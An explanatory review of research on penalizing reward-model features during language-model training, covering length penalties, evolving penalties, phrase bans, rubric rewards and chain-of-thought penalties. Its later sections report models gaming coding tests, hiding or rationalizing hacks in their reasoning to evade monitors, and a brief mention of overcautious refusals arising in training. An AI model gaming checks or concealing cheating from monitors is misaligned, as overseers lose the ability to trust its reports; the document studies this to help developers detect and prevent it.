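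Adding a second penalty, on confidence, would not restore the extra detail that the original reward produced by accident. With both weights at zero, every response would get the same reward, so training would change nothing. The developer would have to reward detail itself. A reward with a weight of 1 on detail and 0 on the other features would raise detail by 1 and leave confidence unchanged. It would also raise length by 0.5, so some growth in length can be a sign that a reward is working.

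The formula tracks averages, so it would miss a model that became more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones by the same amount. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this limit but argue that the biases developers usually target do show up in averages. The exact solution also multiplies starting probabilities, so a response with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. It can therefore explain how a rare style becomes common, but not how a model might start using a style it never used before.

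### Six outcomes of the same penalty

Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy trained on the original reward with the policy trained on the changed one to sort penalties by their effect on true quality and on other spurious features. A feature is spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once the other features are known. Length is spurious in the example because a longer response is no better than a shorter one with the same amount of correct detail.

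The two right-hand columns show how the example would have to change to produce each outcome. The reward weights and the penalty stay the same in every row.

| Outcome | True quality | Other spurious features | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | None moves | 0 | −0.5 |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one moves | −0.5 | −0.5 |
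| No effect | Unchanged | None moves | 0 | 0 |
| Neutral substitution | Unchanged | At least one moves | −0.5 | 0 |
| Overcorrection | Falls | None moves | 0 | 0.5 |
| Harmful substitution | Falls | At least one moves | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The original example is in the last row. If long responses in the starting model had contained less correct detail, perhaps because they rambled, the same penalty would have raised quality by 0.5 while confidence rose just as much. That would be a contaminated success. A developer who looked only at quality would see the improvement but not that the model had become more overconfident.

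The label "no effect" refers to quality and the other spurious features, so response length may still drop. In the example it would drop by a full standard deviation, which might be all the developer wanted. An outcome can also be labeled "success" while other biases remain. In the first row, training raises confidence by 0.6 with or without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues would count the outcome as a success because the penalty didn't change that increase, but anyone interested in confidence would call it persistence.

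"Substitution" is also broader here than in ordinary use, because it includes cases in which the other spurious feature falls. In one of their simulations of harmful substitution, the targeted feature and the other spurious feature are positively correlated. The penalty lowers the targeted feature by about 0.31 and the other by about 0.16, but true quality also falls, by 0.09. This is closer to overcorrection than to one bias replacing another. Identifying substitution in the narrower sense requires knowing whether the other feature rose or fell, not only that it changed.

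Overcorrection can happen because the penalty is too large, and then a smaller one would improve quality. It can also happen because the feature carries real information about quality, and then no size of penalty helps. The example resembles the second case, because removing half of the weight on length also removes half of the gain in detail, and removing all of the weight removes the whole gain. Lamparth and colleagues point to a similar earlier result for classifiers. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) described a model that lost accuracy when it had to ignore a predictive but fragile feature, and more data did not make up the loss.

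The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer uses to estimate the reward model's reliance on the targeted feature. In another simulation by Lamparth and colleagues, the reward included the square of that feature, so the feature could raise the score in some responses and lower it in others. They used the same reward model and starting model with two sets of audit responses. With responses typical of the starting model, the estimated reliance was 1.0, and removing it lowered true quality by 0.10. With responses that averaged 1.5 standard deviations less of the feature, the estimate was −1.4. Subtracting this negative reliance rewarded the policy for the feature and raised true quality by 0.14.

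### Whether real features are correlated in the right way

If the targeted feature is independent of everything else in the starting model, the formula predicts that penalizing it will change no other feature. Whether the account holds therefore depends on correlations that researchers have to measure.

Lamparth and colleagues cite work showing that models may write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate. They also cite experiments in which reward models scored the same response higher when it stated higher confidence. The signs used in the example come from these two findings, and confidence did rise in the length-penalty experiment.

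It is much less clear how a length penalty would affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other readers had blamed the poster. After adjusting for differences between models and posts, they found that responses endorsing the poster were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. If that relation held during training, a length penalty would make endorsement more common. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by a separate yes-or-no verdict from each model, they found no reliable relation with length.

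That data set also has only one response from each model to each post. The covariance in the formula is taken over the different responses a single model might give to the same prompt, because training shifts probability among those responses. A model's endorsements may be shorter across posts because some posts tend to get short, sympathetic responses, and adjusting for the average length of responses to each post removes only part of this effect.

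Lamparth and colleagues also discuss a study that suggests the opposite effect. Beigi and colleagues (2026) found that training a policy to exploit a reward model's bias toward either sycophancy or long responses increased the other behavior as well. Given that correlation, penalizing length should reduce sycophancy. The two results can both hold because the correlation can differ between models, tasks and definitions of sycophancy. A developer therefore can't rely on published results to predict a penalty's effect and has to measure it in the model at hand.

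### The same problem in image classifiers

A similar problem occurs in image recognition. An image classifier can learn shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training pictures without being part of it. For example, it might recognize cows partly by the grass they stand on. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Zhiheng Li and colleagues studied pictures with more than one shortcut. Methods that suppressed a shortcut the researchers had labeled made the classifier rely more on another they had not labeled. The methods did help on pictures with neither shortcut, where the accuracy gap shrank.

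Penalizing a feature of a reward is only partly like removing a cue from an image classifier. A classifier that loses one cue learns new weights for the remaining cues, whereas subtracting a length penalty from a finished reward leaves the other weights unchanged. Retraining the reward model without access to length would be closer to the image case and could produce quite different results.

In the hypothetical example, suppose human raters choose responses according to the original weights, and the new reward model can measure confidence and detail but not length. The best fit to the raters' choices would give confidence a weight of 0.1 and detail a weight of 0.5. Training on that reward would raise detail by 0.5 and confidence by 0.1, as before the penalty, but length would rise by only 0.2 instead of 0.7. The credit that used to go to length would go mostly to correct detail, which is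 what made long responses good. If the reward model can't measure correct detail, the credit will go to whatever else it can measure that tends to come with length, such as the number of headings.

### Traits that spread without being the target

The formula for the shifts closely resembles the Price equation, which evolutionary biologists use. In the equation's simplest form, a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next by the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. A trait can spread because it helps its bearers reproduce, or because it happens to be common among those that reproduce more for other reasons.

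Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived this equation for the reinforcement learning of language models. They call the spread or decline of traits that the reward doesn't target "trait hitchhiking". The equation's estimates closely tracked the measured changes in models' traits during training. This supports the covariance account for real training runs, where the features don't follow a bell curve and the policy may never reach the exact optimum. However, they tested reinforcement learning in general, not what happens when a developer adds a penalty.

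Training can strengthen a trait in a model without the model wanting it, just as a trait can spread among organisms that don't want it. A policy can become more confident under a length penalty even if it doesn't represent the penalty or aim to get around it. So a rise in another feature is weak evidence that the model has a lasting disposition to pursue some end by whatever means are left.

Reinforcement learning might still produce such a disposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers argue that developers need to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits to address the root cause.

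The online post *Physics of RL* proposes that variety in training is one such pressure, because it makes a model more likely to pursue reward itself. For example, if working out what the grader rewards raises the score on every task, training can strengthen that strategy everywhere, whereas it strengthens a habit like writing long answers only on the tasks where long answers score well.

*Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model that compares reasoning about reward with behaviors that earn a high reward without such reasoning. Even when reward-seeking reasoning is rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant. When the starting probability of this reasoning and the variety in training are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is close to a straight line. Each tenfold drop in the starting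 probability therefore multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. This toy model doesn't show how much variety a real language model would need.

If the hypothesis is right, a penalty could have effects that can't be predicted from the starting correlations. A model with a habit of writing at length would move only toward features already associated with shorter responses, but a reward-seeking model could look for anything that still scored well, including a feature uncorrelated with length before training. If such a feature changed in the penalized run but not in a comparison run without the penalty, the change would be hard to explain by the covariance formula alone.

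## Experiments with penalties on length and style

The clearest evidence that penalizing one feature can make another worse comes from the length-penalty experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on general-purpose prompts and scored its responses with a Skywork reward model. The chat model wrote four responses to each prompt, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from a response's score for every 100 tokens it contained. They trained four models at each penalty setting, each with a different random seed.

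They then gave each model 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and asked it to state the probability that its answer was correct. They also tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To measure sycophancy, they pushed back on the model's answers and counted how often it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
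| Mean response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after pushback | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty shortened responses by 34 tokens. Stated confidence rose by 4 percentage points and accuracy on trivia fell by 15 points, while accuracy on MMLU did not change significantly. Confidence also became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72% to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

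The increase in overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues describe came mostly from lower accuracy. The gap between the models' average stated confidence and their average accuracy grew from 24 to 43 points. Higher confidence accounts for only 4 of those 19 points, and lower accuracy accounts for the other 15.

### What the runs without a penalty show

The 12 runs differed only in the penalty and the random seed. The unpenalized models' scores stayed stable, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the drop in accuracy. The size of the drop is much less certain, because only four models had the strongest penalty. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy is 0.29 to 0.52, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for the unpenalized models.

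These comparisons show that the penalty caused the damage, but not how. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the damage to the links between length, hedging and reward described earlier, but they did not test whether, in the trained models' responses, the reward depended more on confidence. They also did not count refusals. More refusals would have lowered the accuracy score, but they think an increase is unlikely.

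The size of the penalty seems to matter. At 4 points, responses were about as long on average as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The harm was clear only at 8 points, which made responses much shorter than before training. A developer who only wanted to stop responses from growing longer might therefore have avoided most of the harm. Lamparth and colleagues instead think the milder penalty had an intermediate effect that four seeds were too few to confirm.

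Training could also have changed features that nobody measured. Lamparth and colleagues describe an audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), which tested the same Skywork reward model for 17 possible faults. In 10 cases, the reward model gave higher scores to a feature that a stronger language model rated as worse, such as triple spaces between words or an invented quotation from a named official. The length-penalty experiment did not check whether either became more common.

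In an earlier experiment with the same kind of penalty, however, Miao and colleagues (2025) found that response quality still declined late in training, and they traced the remaining problem to overcautious refusals. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Miao's team gave examples of the refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty. The refusals could have replaced long responses or been a separate fault that persisted.

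### Shorter replies and sycophancy

The length penalty did not significantly change how often models abandoned correct answers. The rate rose with a penalty of 4 points and partly fell back with a penalty of 8. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the starting model already gave way so often that the rate had little room to rise. This explanation is not very convincing, because the unpenalized models still kept 42% of their correct answers, so a large increase would have been visible. A penalty can evidently make some unwanted features more common without changing others. However, the test covered only giving way under pushback, not praise or endorsement of the user's conduct.

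In an analysis of replies to Reddit posts about personal conflicts, replies that endorsed the poster's behavior tended to be shorter, by about 125 characters or roughly 30 tokens. One likely reason is that telling people they behaved badly usually takes some explanation. If the same difference held between two replies from one model to the same post, the strongest length penalty would favor the endorsing reply by about 2.5 points.

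This finding doesn't show that a length penalty would make models more sycophantic. If the reward model scored the critical reply more than 2.5 points higher, training would still favor it. Endorsing replies were also shorter on average in only six of the eight models. The separate yes-or-no verdicts, which had no reliable relation to length, agreed with the endorsement label on only 72% of the replies. Lamparth and colleagues did not test the effect directly by training a model on personal conflicts with and without the penalty. Still, the finding is a good reason to measure endorsement whenever a developer penalizes length.

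### Penalties that a second model writes during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduced Dynalize, which adds penalties during training as faults appear, because developers can't write penalties in advance for faults they haven't thought of. Every five training steps, a second language model reads 32 recent responses and their reward scores. It looks for flaws that the higher-scoring responses share and can add one new penalty, written as a short description. A smaller model then checks every response against all the active descriptions, and the response loses half a point for each one it matches. The method drops a penalty once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

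The researchers tried this with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two tasks. In the counseling task, the model wrote the next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences scored it. In the other task, the model wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored them. The researchers estimated true quality with separate benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counseling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

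| | Counseling, best score | Counseling, steps 150–200 | Stories, best score | Stories, steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. Adding the penalties lowered the reward model's scores but improved the benchmark results. The same language model wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so the improvement may only reflect that model's bias toward certain responses. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counseling with two other judges, and the penalties' advantage at the end of training was at least as large.

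Without penalties, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With the evolving penalties, "Okay" also spread until a penalty covered it. That penalty described casual filler in general and also gave "Nice" and "Sounds good" as examples, so replacing "Okay" with another casual opener would not have avoided it. Filler became much rarer, but one of the four sample replies from the end of training still opens with "Got it."

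Comparing the total number of faults can show whether the penalties merely replaced some faults with others. Baldo and colleagues checked the final counseling models for all 20 faults that the method had found. Replies from the model trained without penalties averaged more than four faults, while those from the penalized model averaged fewer than two. The totals would have been closer if other faults on the list had simply replaced the penalized ones. The count doesn't include faults that the second model did not detect, but the better benchmark scores suggest that these did not cancel out the gains.

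One fault seems to have recurred in the counseling task. At step 25, the second model wrote a penalty for padding a simple exercise with scientific explanation that the patient had not requested. It wrote similar penalties at steps 57, 102, 162 and 177, even though the method includes a check for duplicates. Training may have shifted the replies toward kinds of unrequested explanation that the earlier penalties didn't cover, which would be substitution on a small scale, or the second model may have just described the same behavior five times. To find out, researchers could keep only the first of these penalties in a new run and count each kind of explanation over time.

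### Retraining the reward model on its known faults

A developer could correct the reward model itself instead of adding penalties during training. Baldo and colleagues tested this for counseling with about 15,000 new preference pairs, which they built from responses generated during training. Each pair contained two responses to the same prompt: a preferred one with none of the known faults and a high score from the old reward model, and a rejected one with at least one fault. They added these pairs to the original set of about 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the old one.

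Training a policy on the new reward model still led to reward hacking. As before, the benchmark score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. When the researchers used their evolving penalties with the new reward model, the second model found 15 faults, which they describe as mostly different from the original ones.

The two lists overlap more than this description suggests. At least six of the 15 faults closely match faults on the original list. Two are about repeating the patient's words before asking a question, two about asking several questions at once, one about offering a menu of possible answers, and one about explaining the clinical reasons for a suggestion. For these faults, the correction was at best incomplete. They may have become less common, but the lists don't include how often each fault occurred.

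The other faults include very short sign-offs, such as "Night.", and calling the patient's observations "really useful". Whether these faults count as substitution depends on their causes, which may differ.

Excessive brevity is the fault that the correction most likely created. Most of the original faults involved padding, so the preferred responses in the new pairs were probably shorter than the rejected ones. A reward model trained on those pairs could learn to score short responses highly in general, and the policy could then earn a good score with a single word.

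Inflated praise looks more like an existing fault, which the old reward model probably favored before anyone tried to correct it. Praise was not on the original list of faults, but Baldo and colleagues found inflated praise of patients' insights in another experiment with the old reward model, in which the policy held longer conversations with a simulated patient.

Even so, the correction could have made praise more common. If replies with long explanations tended to contain little praise, removing the reward for explanations would have increased praise, just as the length penalty increased confidence in the earlier worked example. This would be substitution in the policy, even though the reward model had favored praise from the start.

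The lists could also differ by chance. Two policies trained on the same reward model might pick up different habits, and the second model receives only a small sample of their responses. Baldo and colleagues do not report a repeated run that would show how much the lists normally vary.

Several comparisons would help separate these explanations. Researchers could score the same one-word replies with both reward models to see whether retraining had raised their scores. They could also look for the 15 faults in responses from a policy trained on the old reward model. Retraining another reward model on 15,000 ordinary pairs would show whether the specific corrections mattered or any additional data would have had the same effect. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that fixing a list of known faults did not make the reward model safe to train against for long, but it does not show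 how many of the later faults the correction caused.

### Banned phrases and formatting

When a phrase is banned, the model has to write something else in its place. The replacements may be varied, or a new stock phrase may take over. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of ban on phrases that models overuse in fiction. Gemma-3-12b, for example, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as human writers do.

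Their first method monitors the text as the model generates it. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the start of the phrase, makes its first token less likely and samples again. This removed every banned phrase at the strictest setting, but it slowed the model down considerably. Their second method, final token preference optimization (FTPO), trains the model at the points where banned phrases begin. If a story starts "Once upon a time, Princess", the training makes "Elara" less likely and several other names, such as "Nadia" and "Freya", more likely.

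The researchers compared FTPO with DPO, the training method used in the earlier sycophancy experiments. Here, DPO raised only one alternative in each example. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-12b, with vocabulary variety indexed so that the original model scores 100.

| | Reduction in banned phrases | Writing quality (out of 100) | Vocabulary variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 67.8 | 100 |
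| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The DPO models may have lost variety because they replaced the banned phrases with a small set of new ones. The loss could also reflect more general damage, since their writing became repetitive and sometimes incoherent. Paech and colleagues do not report which phrases replaced the banned ones. Their software's settings include a comment that additional rounds catch "slop that emerges after the initial set is banned", so they evidently expected some replacement. But the settings they published for the list of 2,000 phrases add no new bans in later rounds.

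After FTPO, Gemma's list of most overused words and phrases was closer to the lists for human authors than any other model's list was. This is some evidence that FTPO didn't simply replace Gemma's overused phrases with equally artificial ones, although the comparison used only the order of the phrases on each list, not how heavily each model or author overused them.

Jon and colleagues (2023), whom Paech and colleagues cite, noted that models can get around a ban with small spelling changes or related forms of the same word. A count of the exact phrase would miss these substitutes, so the ban would appear completely successful.

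Formatting is a clearer case of persistence. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) tested 12 models with an instruction to write in plain prose. Headings, bullet points and other visible formatting almost disappeared in all of them, but the effect on em dashes varied widely. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 9.09 em dashes per 1,000 words to 0.19, and GPT-4.1 only from 10.62 to 9.10. GPT-4.1's dashes were slightly more common before the bullet points disappeared, though someone who first noticed them afterward might take them for a replacement.

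### Rewards built from checklists

Developers sometimes replace the reward model's single score with a rubric, which is a checklist for each prompt. A language model grades the response on each item, and the reward is a weighted total. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way on medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models then judged the medical responses, and they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric but the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

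On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The likely reason is that rubric items about what to include carried 90.2% of the weight, while items about accuracy or things to avoid carried only 8.6%. The experiment doesn't test substitution, because the researchers did not add or remove a penalty.

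They did, however, change the grader. With a weak grader, the policy learned to earn credit it did not deserve. For instance, the grader accepted responses that met only part of a requirement, or that mentioned the right topic without making the specific point. A stronger grader made about one-seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. All the kinds of exploitation therefore fell together, as one would hope from a fix that goes beyond a single feature, and there was no sign that blocking one kind had made another more common.

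A rubric can penalize a behavior with a negatively weighted item, but a response can earn the lost points back on other items. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that when a reward adds up separate items, a response can make up for failing an important one by meeting several easier ones. For example, if a rubric subtracts 2 points for flattery and adds 1 point each for a summary and a disclaimer, a flattering response that includes both loses no points overall.

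This helps explain how a penalized behavior can survive, but not why a penalty would make a new behavior more common. The summary and the disclaimer were each worth a point before the developer penalized flattery, and they still are afterwards. To prevent such trade-offs, a developer can group several items and award the points only if the response satisfies all of them.

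## Penalties and prohibitions that remove the admission but not the act

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers search this text for signs of misconduct, usually with the help of a second model. For example, a coding model might write that it can't solve a problem and will get past the tests some other way. Doing so is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Penalizing the model's admission can remove the evidence while the cheating continues, whereas a length penalty leaves the new, more confident replies visible.

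### Why silent cheating can score best

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that passes a set of tests. On a hard problem, its honest attempts pass 20% of the time, and cheating always works. Cheating without mentioning it lowers the model's score by the equivalent of 0.05 points, perhaps because the model makes more mistakes when it can't write down its plan.

The table shows the average score with no penalty and with each of two 1-point penalties. One applies whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The other applies whenever an inspection of the code finds cheating, which happens 90% of the time regardless of what the model wrote in its reasoning.

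| | No penalty | Penalty for mentioning cheating | Penalty for cheating found in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cheating, mentioned | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Cheating, not mentioned | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Open cheating scores best without a penalty, and silent cheating scores best when the penalty applies only to mentioning the cheating. Increasing that penalty wouldn't help, because silent cheating never incurs it. The penalty based on the code makes honest work score best. If the inspection found only 70% of the cheating, cheating would again score higher than honest work, but open cheating would still score higher than silent cheating (0.30 against 0.25), so training would not favor hiding it. A slightly larger penalty would then make honest work score best again.

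In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) analyzed a more general version of this problem. When a penalty cancels the reward for detected cheating, concealed cheating earns more than open cheating if concealment saves more reward by avoiding detection than it loses in other ways. Concealed cheating must also earn more than honest work, so Hochberg expects it mainly on tasks that the model isn't confident it can solve. In the example, a model whose honest attempts passed 97% of the time would earn the most by working honestly once it lost a point for mentioning cheating.

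As with the length penalty, the model doesn't need to intend to hide anything. If silent cheating is rare at first, it takes time to spread, so a penalty can appear to work for a while. Hochberg's conditions are exact only within the mathematical model, and they haven't been tested on language models.

### Google's run with a penalty on reasoning

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a real case in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning, during a small training run that was not part of any production model. The forum writer Vincent Cheng quoted the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). Over the run, hacking-related wording became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to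 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the wording would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was hacking more.

In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the wording to decline. It does not show that the pressure also caused the 26% rise, because reinforcement learning can increase hacking without any penalty on reasoning. The safest reading is that hacking persisted and silent hacks replaced some of the open ones. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, cited the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what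 its models write in their reasoning.

### Telling a model not to cheat

Even when nothing penalizes a model's reasoning, an instruction may affect what the model admits if training still rewards cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models on difficult programming problems. The tests had known weaknesses, so a program could pass without solving the problem. The system prompt described these weaknesses and, in four of five versions, added a comment. One comment asked the model to hack, one made passing the tests the only goal, one forbade hacking, and one called hacking undesirable and said that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. The reward depended on passing the tests and on the format of the reasoning, not on its content.

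All four models learned to hack under every version of the prompt. Almost all the programs that passed were hacks, and a stricter evaluator found hardly any real solutions. The two prohibitions only delayed hacking and modestly reduced it.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether the reasoning acknowledged each confirmed hack, hid it or presented it as legitimate. The table shows the percentage of hacks that each model acknowledged.

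| Model | Hacking requested | Passing is the only goal | No comment | Hacking forbidden | Hacking called misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 98 | 99 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 99 | 99 | 98 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 98 | 20 | 4 | 59 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 99 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 90 |

Only the smaller Qwen model fits the simple account that a prohibition makes a model hack silently instead of openly. The larger Qwen model hid its hacks as often when the prompt made no comment on them as when it forbade them. Llama acknowledged fewer hacks when the prompt forbade them but more when the prompt called them misaligned. Gemma usually acknowledged its hacks even under a prohibition.

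When the prompt called hacking misaligned, the smaller Qwen model's reasoning also presented 61% of its hacks as legitimate or even as a way to prevent hacking. The model still recognized the same techniques as hacks in multiple-choice questions. But when the researchers asked about code it was supposedly considering writing, it sometimes answered that the technique would prevent hacking. Training under this prompt made such answers more common.

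*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for this kind of result. If breaking a rule earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training can favor treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. It can also favor reasoning that justifies the violation, even if the reward doesn't depend directly on that reasoning.

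Models can also stop admitting their hacks without any prohibition. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues taught the same four models about the testing environment through training documents and used a prompt that did not mention hacking. The two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks, while Llama and Gemma hid or disguised nearly all of theirs. Gemma had been the most open of the four about its hacks when the prompt described the environment's weaknesses. A model's failure to admit a hack is therefore weak evidence that an instruction or penalty caused the silence.

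Instructions can work much better when they resolve a conflict that led to the cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a specification and a test that contradicted it. Five of seven models cheated, in 88% of episodes overall. They sometimes reasoned that the tests were "the source of truth" or that the rule against cheating applied only in normal cases. Adding one sentence specifying which requirement took priority reduced cheating to zero in 280 episodes. In 279 of them, the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict, so the instruction changed the act and produced a useful admission. Unlike the models that Hu and colleagues trained, these agents were not being rewarded for cheating while they followed the instruction.

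### Penalties aimed at the cheating itself

Penalties can suppress cheating when they target the act and are strong enough. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several penalties while training Qwen3-8B on programming problems. They used a prompt that permitted shortcuts because the model took them in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts under a neutral prompt.

One penalty used a classifier that looked for word patterns in the submitted files. The other two used probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activations. For the self-report penalty, the researchers gave the model its finished work, followed by the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the fixed answer "Yes", then read the activations at that point. For the behavior-trained penalty, they read the activations while the model wrote the code. They had trained this probe to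 recognize shortcuts, including ones that failed the tests.

The reward was 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus the monitor's score (0 to 1) times the penalty strength. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged which passing programs were honest. The results below are from held-out problems. The training mixture included some problems with faulty tests that only a shortcut could pass. Cheating rates are percentages of passing programs, and honest pass rates are percentages of all attempts.

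| Penalty strength | Cheating, self-report | Honest passes, self-report | Cheating, behavior-trained | Honest passes, behavior-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 8.2 | 81.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 17.3 | 81.3 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 38.8 | 20.7 | 29.8 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 28.5 | 2.7 | 27.4 |

At a strength of 10, both penalties nearly eliminated cheating and more than tripled the rate of honest passes. The judge that identified cheating played no part in the reward, so the drop was not just in the score the model had trained against. An honest solution could still be incorrect. With the behavior-trained penalty, only 15.6% of attempts were honest and also passed a hidden set of tests, up from 5.8% with no penalty.

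The weak penalties left much of the cheating in place. At a strength of 1 or less, a program that cheats and gets the highest possible monitor score still earns at least as much as an honest program that fails. After longer training at a strength of 1, cheating fell to 0% with the penalty based on the behavior-trained probe, compared with 51% with the one based on the self-report probe. At a strength of 0.5, the behavior-trained penalty was still the worse of the two.

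The word-based penalty failed even at a strength of 10. After 240 training steps, cheating made up 46% of the passing programs in training. At first, the word-based classifier had ranked cheating programs above honest ones 96% of the time, but by then it did so only 14% of the time, so a developer who relied on its score would have missed most of the cheating. The behavior-trained probe, which the researchers had not used in that run's training, still flagged 96% of it.

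A monitor can also be useful without reading internal activations. A penalty based on 22 simple features of the code and tests kept cheating to 1.2% over the same number of steps. The important difference between monitors is whether their scores keep tracking cheating as the model changes. Jiang and colleagues tested only small models for up to 360 steps, and warn that longer training or stronger models might weaken a penalty faster.

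### Whether to penalize reasoning at all

Developers who don't penalize a model's reasoning give up a possible way to reduce cheating to preserve evidence of it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that readable reasoning is a valuable but possibly fragile way to detect intent to misbehave, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

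In an OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), which Hochberg summarizes, researchers penalized a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. Early in training, the penalized model was more capable than one trained without the penalty. But after prolonged training, it still cheated and no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may have to avoid strong pressure on reasoning and accept some loss of performance, which they called a "monitorability tax".

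According to Hochberg, OpenAI now leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag a training sample. This avoids teaching the model to evade those monitors, but if the sample earned its reward by cheating, training still reinforces the cheating.

Leaving reasoning alone also doesn't guarantee it will stay informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) had found that reinforcement learning can increase this control, and it predicted that reasoning would become harder to monitor as models improved. Hu and colleagues also cite work by Hadida and colleagues (2026) showing that penalizing disclosure in a model's final output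 can make its reasoning less open.

Developers can train on reasoning without penalizing admissions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output, without using a monitor. It made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one that researchers had trained against a monitor. But the method makes misconduct easier to see without reducing the reward a model gets for it, so developers would still need a way to stop it.

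The evidence favors using admissions to find cheating, then changing the reward for the cheating itself. If a model's reasoning reveals a weakness in a test, for example, the developer can fix the test so that neither open nor silent cheating passes. In the payoff example, honest attempts would then score best. Hochberg cautions that developers can fix only the weaknesses they find, so repeated fixes may still favor cheating that their monitors miss.

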